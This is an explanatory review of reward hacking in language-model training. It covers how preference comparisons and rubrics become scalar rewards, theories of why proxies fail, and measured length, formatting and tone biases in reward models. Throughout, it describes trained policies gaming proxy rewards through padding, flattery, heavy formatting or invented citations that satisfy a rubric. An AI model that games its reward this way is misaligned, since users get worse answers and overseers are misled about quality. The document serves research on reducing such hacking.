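# Scalar reward models and rubric-based judging as targets of reward hacking

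## How preference scores and rubrics become rewards

Scalar reward models and rubric-based judges both turn an opinion about an answer into a number that developers can use to train a language model. A scalar reward model learns from human comparisons to give each answer a single score, without an explanation. A rubric-based judge is a second language model that checks the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. Developers use both for tasks such as medical advice, essays and ordinary conversation, where no answer key or test suite can settle whether an answer is good.

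Training raises a model's reward score, which is only a proxy for quality, so the model can learn to raise the score without getting better, a problem called reward hacking. With scalar reward models, the common symptoms are padded answers, heavy formatting and a flattering tone. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites this weakness as a reason to train on rubrics instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) objects that the added structure of rubrics leaves the core problem in place, because a rubric score is also a proxy.

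### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A explains only that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Answer B suggests paracetamol instead and tells the user to check with a pharmacist, but doesn't mention bleeding. A human labeler reads both and picks A. The training data includes the question, the two answers and the fact that A won, but not the labeler's reason.

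*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons like this for its InstructGPT models, the best-known early example of the method. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so another labeler could have ranked many of those pairs the other way.

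To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that it wins depends on how its strength compares with its rival's. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

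The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of a next-word prediction. If it scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted 69% chance that a labeler prefers A. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example the labeler chose A, so the loss is 0.37, and the update raises A's score a little and lowers B's. If the labeler had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17 and the update more than twice as strong, in the opposite direction.

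The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. (OpenAI's team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged 0.) A difference of 0.8 is the best fit for a pair on which 69 of 100 labelers would choose A. It reflects what share of labelers prefer A but not why, so if longer or warmer answers tended to win, the fitted scores can reward length or tone as readily as medical accuracy.

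### From criteria to a score

The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use lists of criteria to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently of one another. In training, each prompt usually gets its own rubric. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first item requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check. A later item calls for informative and engaging language, and judging that is nearly as subjective as giving an overall rating, even though the criterion is written down.

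Language models can also write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models generate 7 to 20 rubric items per prompt from a reference answer.

For the warfarin question, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor | 2 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen (a fault) | −4 |

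A judge, meaning a language model that grades answers, reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion met or not met. Some papers call it a verifier when it applies a rubric. An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into one reward. The rule that Mahmoud and colleagues use gives credit for each good thing present and each fault absent:

reward = (weights of the desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of the faults avoided) / (sizes of all the weights added together)

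Answer A meets only the criterion worth 5 and avoids the fault, so it scores (5 + 4)/14. Answer B meets the criteria worth 3 and 2 and avoids the fault, so it scores (3 + 2 + 4)/14. Both scores equal 9/14, or about 0.64, so they don't show that one answer gave the warning and the other gave the practical advice. A developer who stores the verdicts on each criterion can still see this difference.

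The weights also determine how much meeting one criterion makes up for failing another, sometimes with odd results. An answer that meets all three desired criteria but recommends a dose of ibuprofen scores 10/14, more than either A or B. An answer with nothing useful in it scores 4/14 because it doesn't recommend a dose. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing faults as positive criteria, such as "the response avoids misinformation", but the arithmetic is the same if the weights are unchanged. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe one large rubric system with vetoes. If recommending a dose triggered a veto here, the answer that did so would no longer score higher than A and B.

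### One number, formed in different ways

Preference scores and rubrics both usually reach the training algorithm as a single number. They differ in whether anyone states the criteria before that number is computed. A rubric's scores are usually combined into a weighted sum, but Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that a rubric can also feed training as a list of separate scores or as a preference between two answers.

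Comparisons of "reward models" with "rubrics" tend to combine this difference with others that can vary separately, such as where the grader comes from. A scalar reward model learns its standards by fitting preference comparisons, while a prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Those instructions need not include a rubric. In one baseline, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer from 1 to 10 with no criteria, which left the standard behind the rating as unstated as the one behind any learned score.

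A judge given a rubric may still return only one overall verdict. In the variant that the same researchers call implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric with its weights and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody can tell afterwards which criteria affected the rating. In their explicit variant, the judge evaluates each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results.

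Written standards can also fail to reach the grader. OpenAI's labelers followed detailed instructions, and when they evaluated finished models they used yes-or-no marks to flag made-up facts and missed constraints, much as a rubric judge would. But the only human judgment used in the loss function in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is which answer the labelers preferred. The project prioritized helpfulness in the training comparisons, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A score fitted to the training comparisons reflects the first set of priorities, but the score itself doesn't show this.

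Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, falls between preference scoring and rubric-based judging. In Lambert's account, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and ordinary preference training then uses those choices. The principles shape the training data, but the reward model fitted to that data scores answers without taking the principles as input.

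| Set-up | Grader | Form of the verdict | Does the grader read written criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT reward model | Learned | One score | No |
| Reward model in Constitutional AI | Learned | One score | No, though the model that picked the winners did |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | Prompted | One rating | No |
| Rubric with implicit aggregation | Prompted | One rating | Yes |
| Rubric with explicit aggregation | Prompted | One verdict per criterion, then a sum | Yes |

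An experiment comparing the top row with the bottom row changes three things at once, so if the rubric did better, we would not know which change mattered. The third and fourth rows differ only in the written criteria, and the last two differ mainly in whether the judge gives separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues trained models under all three of the prompted set-ups, so their results are more informative than a comparison between a reward model and a rubric.

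### What training does with the number

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the grader returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Over many thousands of prompts, whatever features of an answer tend to raise the reward become more common.

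Most rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to predict the reward, then reinforce answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers sampled from the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues used 16). Training then makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

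If the two warfarin answers are in a group of four with one answer that satisfies the whole rubric (14/14) and one that contains nothing useful (4/14), the average is 9/14, the same score A and B each received. The reward makes the complete answer more likely and the useless one less likely, but doesn't push A or B in either direction. The difference between a bleeding warning and a referral to the pharmacist therefore has no effect on the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group gets the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

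In its standard form, GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If half the answers in a group meet a criterion and all the answers otherwise score the same on the rubric, those that meet it get the same push whether its weight is 2 or 5, because the division rescales the gap. Likewise, if a scalar reward model scores equally good answers to a prompt and gives half of them a slightly higher score for their bullet points, the update favors bullet points as strongly as it would if the gap were large.

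Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In OpenAI's version for InstructGPT, the reward for an answer falls in proportion to the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since the start of training. If an answer is now 100 times as probable, that logarithm is about 4.6, and with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 its reward falls by 0.46. OpenAI said the penalty was meant to limit overoptimization of the reward model, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the same kind of penalty in its GRPO objective, and Shan and Shao describe it as typical for rubric rewards. The penalty limits how far the model drifts, regardless of direction. An added safety warning and an added row of bullet points receive the same penalty if the starting model was equally unlikely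 to write them.

### When the number and the quality part ways

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and it stands in for the quality being sought. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the gap between the score and that quality as common to human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checkers, because each gives the same score to many different behaviors. Broadly defined, reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while the quality stays the same or falls.

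Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which requires that optimizing the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "poor" as worse on the true reward than the policy that training started from. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a looser test, under which a policy is hacking if it earns a high reward from the judge used in training but shows a large gap between that judge's score and a stronger judge's score on unfamiliar prompts.

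These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same training run. Suppose a policy's proxy reward rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while its true quality, on the same scale, rises from 0.40 to 0.50. *Correlated Proxies* would not count this as reward hacking, because the policy improved, but the looser test probably would, because three quarters of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in true quality. A finding of "reward hacking" may therefore describe a model that got worse or one that improved less than its score suggests.

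Experimenters also cannot measure true quality directly, so they estimate it with a reference judge, a stronger model or panel that they keep out of training. *Rubric Dropout* uses a single stronger model from a different family, while Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three from different developers. Both papers caution that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

A reference judge that applies the same rubric can catch a criterion wrongly marked as met, but not a fault that the rubric omits. For example, a perfect judge using that rubric would still award 14/14 to an answer to the warfarin question that met the three desired criteria and recommended no dose of ibuprofen but cited a nonexistent study. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had judges compare answers without a rubric.

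## Theory: what a single score leaves out and how optimization uses it

### Several rewards can fit the same comparisons

A preference dataset records which answer won, and more than one reward can account for the same winners. Suppose that in every pair the winner is one unit better than the loser and also 100 words longer. The winner leads by one point whether the reward is one point per unit of quality, one point per 100 words, or half a point per unit of quality plus half a point per 100 words. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this lead, so all three rewards fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. They rank answers differently only when the longer answer is worse, and this dataset contains no such pairs.

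Real datasets contain such pairs. In open preference datasets, the longer answer won 56–63% of the time, according to figures from Singhal and colleagues cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The other pairs are evidence that labelers wanted something besides length. Even so, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

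Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how length can gain weight even when labelers ignore it. They analyze Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They describe each answer by its causal features, which determine its quality, and its spurious features, such as length. They assume that changing a spurious feature alone never changes a labeler's choice, so the correct weight on length is zero. When the policy scores answers by a weighted sum of features, DPO is the same kind of fit as a Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear score, so the argument applies to that reward model too.

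When training begins, the model has no preference on any pair, and the first update moves each weight in proportion to the average gap between winners and losers on that feature. If winners average 50 words longer, length gains weight at the first step. Later updates could undo this, so the researchers also work out where training settles, using an approximation that holds while score differences stay small. With one quality feature and one length feature, their equation reduces to:

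weight on length ∝ (mean length gap × mean squared quality gap) − (mean quality gap × mean product of the two gaps)

Each gap is the winner's value minus the loser's. Suppose winners are better by 1 unit in half the pairs and by 3 units in the other half, and are longer by 1 unit on average in both halves. The expression then equals (1 × 5) − (2 × 2) = 1. If the length gap has a variance of 1, the fitted weight on length is half the weight on quality, even though quality alone decided every comparison. This happens because the fit favors a similar score lead for the winner in every pair, and length adds to that lead when the two answers are close in quality.

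If the length gap grows in step with the quality gap, averaging 1 unit in the first half and 3 in the second, the two terms cancel, (2 × 5) − (2 × 5), and length gets no weight. The terms also cancel if labelers choose at random in exactly the proportions the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from quality alone. Length gains weight when it helps predict the winner beyond what a weighted sum of the quality features already predicts. By the theorem, this happens "generically", meaning in all but special cases like these. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weight is large or that it favors longer answers.

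More data of the same kind doesn't remove the misplaced weight on length. Moya and colleagues split the model's error in deployment into error from having too few samples, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and error from a change in how length relates to quality, which more data doesn't reduce. The misplaced weight does no harm if that relation never changes, but reinforcement learning tends to change it because a policy can learn to write longer answers without making them better.

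The researchers tested this in artificial settings. They trained a small neural network on pairs in which spurious features went along with quality, then tested it with the relation reversed. Accuracy was about 25% whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between hotels whose street number, lobby size and similar details tracked their true value. It chose correctly 92% of the time when the pattern held, 74% when the pattern was removed and 64% when it was reversed. The correlation in that training data was 0.99, far stronger than the link between length and winning in real comparisons, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a language model but not how strong it is in practice.

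Ordinary accuracy tests can miss flaws in a learned reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports control tasks, including one with a robot arm near a person's head, in which learned rewards did well on held-out comparisons but produced poor policies. The learned rewards gave those policies higher scores than policies trained on the true reward. On some tasks the failure persisted as the dataset grew, while on others it was serious only with the smallest dataset.

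As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with the winner chosen by coin flip. A model that favors the longer answer in a tie is right half the time, but the loss penalizes wrong predictions more than it rewards right ones, so training weakens the preference. Adding ties whose answers differed sharply in their spurious features raised the hotel model's accuracy under the reversed pattern from 64% to 87%, without lowering it when the original pattern held.

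Tie training still requires someone to recognize that two answers are equally good. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' plain-language account, a reader asked what happens if the labeler can see only whether an answer looks good. The researchers replied that ties can reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance, but cannot make the model better than the most careful judgment available.

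### One score for people who disagree

Labelers who ignore length may still want different things. If answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with answer B, the best-fitting score lead for A is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether every labeler finds the choice close and picks A six times in ten, or 60% of labelers would always pick A and the other 40% find A unacceptable.

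*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the reward model, which can include the labeler's identity, income or instructions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) makes the related causal argument that differences in users' objectives can confound preference data, and that a reward model that ignores these differences may fail on new texts and contexts.

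Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

This rule can rank a majority's favorite second. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a terse answer to a medium one, and a medium one to a padded one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, the padded one next and the terse one least. The terse answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The medium answer beats the terse one 40% of the time and the padded one every time, so its average is 70% and it ranks first. If the developer drops the padded answer from the dataset, the terse answer ranks first instead.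 The score therefore depends on which other answers were in the comparisons, as well as on what labelers think of the answer itself.

Borda count also gives little weight to how much an answer matters to someone. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 units from hearing about it and 80% lose 1. Mentioning it has an average value of +1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. If the minority gained only 2 units, the average value would be −0.4 but the comparisons would be the same, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons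 don't always reveal which answer has the higher average value.

They also prove that if the variation from hidden context has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

To test the theory on real data, the researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic in which labelers judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together. They then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

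| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves was not given the instruction behind each label, and it often favored helpfulness at the expense of safety. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. The better of their two versions ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. These figures come from scoring prepared answers rather than from training a policy, but they show that some of the lost information can be recovered without a rubric.

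A rubric can make the conflict between helpfulness and safety explicit by listing them as separate criteria. Whoever sets the weights must then decide how much helpfulness can make up for a lack of safety. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model sets this tradeoff by default.

### How a small lead becomes a near certainty

Training can turn a lead as small as 0.4 or 0.5 points into near certainty. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues give the usual training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, which measures the drift.

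The best possible policy under this objective follows from a short argument. For each answer, take the reward minus β × ln(probability after training / probability before training). At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability toward an answer with a higher value would improve the objective. Solving for the new probability gives:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

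If a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers 0.5 higher, it predicts that labelers will mildly prefer the longer one, 62% to 38%. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, then with β = 0.1 the reward multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(5), or about 148, and the policy writes it instead of the shorter one 99.3% of the time.

| β | Share of longer answers at the optimum |
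|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% |

At β = 1, the policy writes the longer answer exactly as often as the reward model predicts labelers would choose it. A smaller β turns a slight statistical preference into something close to a rule. Likewise, with the 60:40 split between labelers, the policy writes the majority's choice 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1.

The two answers in the example so far were equally good, so quality hasn't suffered. Suppose instead that the shorter answer deserves 0.4 more for its content. The longer answer still scores 0.1 higher, and with β = 0.1 the policy writes it 73% of the time, up from 50%, so quality falls even though the proxy reward rises.

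The formula describes the end point of training, and real runs usually stop well short of it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model writes the longer answer only once in 1,000 attempts, the same lead of 0.5 raises the share of longer answers to about 13%. Experiments that measure when proxy reward and quality diverge are therefore needed to show how much of this happens in practice.

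The formula also applies to rubric rewards. In the warfarin rubric above, a criterion worth 2 of the 14 points adds 0.14 to the reward. With β = 0.1, this turns equal odds into about 81 to 19, whether the answer meets the criterion or the judge wrongly marks it as met.

### How much a proxy can leave out

No proxy matches quality perfectly, so it would help to know which mismatches are safe. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

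proxy(policy 1) < proxy(policy 2), while true(policy 1) > true(policy 2)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. As a rule of thumb, items are safe to omit if together they matter less than any single item that remains.

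Even the harmless case becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random policy is possible, a non-constant proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Language models sample their words at random, so in this strict sense nearly every preference score and rubric is hackable.

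The result shows that a harmful change is possible, but Skalse and colleagues point out that many of the reversed pairs involve behavior that training would be unlikely to reach. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* described earlier. Neither definition favors rubrics or preference scores in general, since the outcome depends on which answers a particular proxy ranks wrongly.

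### Is compression the cause?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, including its truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward compresses them into far less information, so a valid proof and an invented one can get the same score. The reward still reflects easily measured features such as length and a deferential style, and training amplifies them. They add that the policy and the evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

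Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricBench* that scalar reward models are prone to hacking because they compress preferences into opaque scores, and that breaking quality into criteria a judge can check makes hacking harder. Many developers have drawn the same practical conclusion.

One weakness of this argument is that a single number can be a good reward. In the survey's notation, the true objective is also a single number for each answer. A score that ranked every answer correctly would be safe despite the compression, so the problem must come from the information that compression loses. Adding up a rubric's verdicts also loses distinctions, as the tie between the two warfarin answers showed.

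The survey also lists rubric grading among the settings in which a policy can exploit the evaluator. If "compression" covers every difference between a reward and what people want, the hypothesis fits any example of reward hacking and predicts little about rubrics. A testable version has to make the narrower prediction that hacking will decrease when the judge records more separate distinctions before combining them.

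The main rival explanation is that the reward leaves out some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose owner cares about several attributes but gives it an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource. The paper proves that if optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resource to improve an attribute in the objective, and raise its score.

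They illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Each starts at 5, none can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy, which is the sum of the two included values, rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value to the designer falls from 20 to 14.1.

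A rubric that adds up separate verdicts gives any quality outside its criteria a weight of zero, however many criteria it has. The warfarin answer from the earlier example, which cites a nonexistent study, could therefore still get full marks. A scalar reward model might do better here, because labelers who compare whole answers may notice the invented study and choose the other answer, even if nobody thought to list invented studies as a fault. But length and tone also influence their choices.

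A quality with zero weight won't necessarily collapse, however. The formula for the optimal policy implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had before training. Training should therefore make invented studies more common only if they help an answer meet a criterion, as they do when the rubric asks for supporting evidence and the judge accepts fake citations. The theorem's strongest conclusion depends on scarcity, which holds for some qualities and not others. Making an answer more thorough makes it harder to keep brief, but a policy that learns more medicine may improve on both listed and unlisted qualities.

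Models often seem to omit criteria when they write rubrics. On the *RubricBench* test, Zhang and colleagues found that judging was 27 points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones. The models could check explicit instructions, but they struggled to infer the implicit requirements that experts prioritized, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the objective as conditions change, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. Under further assumptions, they prove that the machine keeps improving things for its owner if the updates are frequent enough. For rubric training, this would mean watching the policy's answers for new faults and adding criteria for them before they spread.

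### What each account predicts

Both accounts allow rubrics to help, but they predict different results when researchers change one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change or measurement | If lost distinctions are the main problem | If omitted qualities are the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same rubric, but separate verdicts instead of one overall rating | Hacking falls | Little change in unlisted faults |
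| More criteria that divide up the same qualities | Hacking falls | Little change |
| A new criterion for a fault the rubric missed | A modest gain, like that from any extra criterion | That fault falls sharply |
| Faults that grow during training | The same surface cues, such as length and tone, under most rubrics | Different faults under different rubrics, depending on what each leaves out |

The analysis by Moya and colleagues also predicts that collecting more comparisons of the same kind should do little to reduce a scalar reward model's learned bias toward length, while comparisons that break the link between length and quality should reduce it.

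A rubric can list the right qualities and still fail if the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't. In that case, a more accurate judge using the same rubric should reduce the hacking, which it would not do if the problem were a quality missing from the rubric.

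## Tests of reward models: length, formatting and tone

A score fitted to comparisons can give weight to length or style even when labelers judge by quality, but theory doesn't establish how much weight real reward models give them. Researchers can measure this without training a policy by having a reward model score answers they select. Some check whether scores rise with a feature such as length. Others edit one feature of an answer and compare the scores before and after, or check whether a wrong but attractive answer outscores a correct but plain one.

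### What each design can show

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The scores correlated strongly with length. The researchers treated length as a confounder, a feature that accompanies quality in the data without being part of it. But the same correlation would appear if the longer answers were better.

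Matched edits try to rule that out. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as the average difference in score between two versions of an answer that differ in nothing else:

effect = average of [score(answer with the feature) − score(same answer without it)]

A language model can write the second version, but it often changes more than it should. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and someone comparing only the two scores would attribute the increase to the new first letter.

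The remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the text again, back to a vowel, and compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, and both score −5.6, so the measured effect is zero, as it should be. The method works if GPT-4o makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. Tests of length may not meet the first condition, because lengthening an answer tends to add details and shortening it tends to remove them.

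The third design uses pairs with a clear right answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives two replies to a question about why leaves change color in autumn. One is long, opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. FsfairX, an openly released scalar reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the true one. That ranking is clearly wrong, but the pair doesn't show which feature caused it, because the answers differ in several ways.

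### Length

Reber and colleagues tested several high-scoring reward models with both correlation and double rewriting. Correlation gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did, and the researchers concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of using correlation.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting and still found a bias. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models, and had GPT-4o write a longer and a shorter version of each answer. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork. On average, these models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority chose the longer version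 in only 33.7% of pairs. So, on average, in at least 26 of every 100 pairs, the models favored the longer version and the human majority did not.

Both findings can be right. A rate of 60% is close to an even split, which is consistent with a much smaller effect than the correlations suggest. The preference still counts as a bias because people who read the same pairs mostly preferred the other response.

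Shinoda and colleagues looked for five biases in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. They sorted the pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy on pairs where the better answer had more of the feature, then on pairs where it had less.

| Feature | FsfairX | GRM, 2B | INF, 70B |
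|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% / 77.9% | 89.9% / 89.3% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Number of paragraphs | 93.2% / 75.6% | 92.8% / 90.7% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Share of words that overlap with the question | 79.5% / 82.5% | 92.2% / 89.9% | 97.4% / 95.7% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% / 71.1% | 94.3% / 85.6% | 97.9% / 90.7% |

FsfairX scored 17 points lower when the better answer was shorter, while the other two models' scores barely changed. INF was the top model on RewardBench as of December 2025, so a strong reward model can do well on this test whichever answer is longer. The sorted groups contain different questions, so some of the gaps may come from one group being harder.

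RewardBench is poorly suited to testing the fifth feature, bold text. When the better answer had less bold text, the three models scored 100%, 66.7% and 66.7%, which is consistent with there being only three such pairs.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer answers with particular formatting features. For each feature, they made 200 pairs of answers by removing the feature from answers that had it. They then recorded how often a model chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half, so 50% means no preference.

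| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |

All four strongly favored bold text, but the three trained reward models did not favor every kind of decoration. FsfairX and OffsetBias usually chose the version without emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several other biases, favored lists more than FsfairX did. ArmoRM scores several attributes of an answer separately, somewhat like a rubric. It was nearly neutral on lists and emojis but chose bold text 98% of the time.

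The test designs can give opposite results for the same model. FsfairX was 20 points less accurate on RewardBench when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, which suggests that it favors them. But in the matched edits, it scored the version without them higher 71.5% of the time. The results probably differ because exclamation marks in RewardBench are correlated with longer answers or easier questions, so the matched edits are more reliable.

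To see whether people share these preferences, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues counted features in answers that had won or lost earlier comparisons. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words, 20% longer than the losers' 160. In GPT-4's judgments on the AlpacaEval benchmark, winning answers were 36% longer than the losers. People also favored bold text and lists, though generally less than GPT-4 did, and they did not share its preference for emojis and links.

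The difference in length was only 13% in the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 had rated each of its answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the answer with the higher average was the winner. The researchers suggest that rating these qualities separately weakened the biases. This would favor rubrics, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that reward models scored the more structured version of an answer higher in 89.5% of pairs. The crowd workers' choices agreed with the models' in about 85% of pairs, so people favored structure about as often as the models did. But the paper's appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery, probably by mistake. If the experiment used that instruction, the pairs may not isolate structure.

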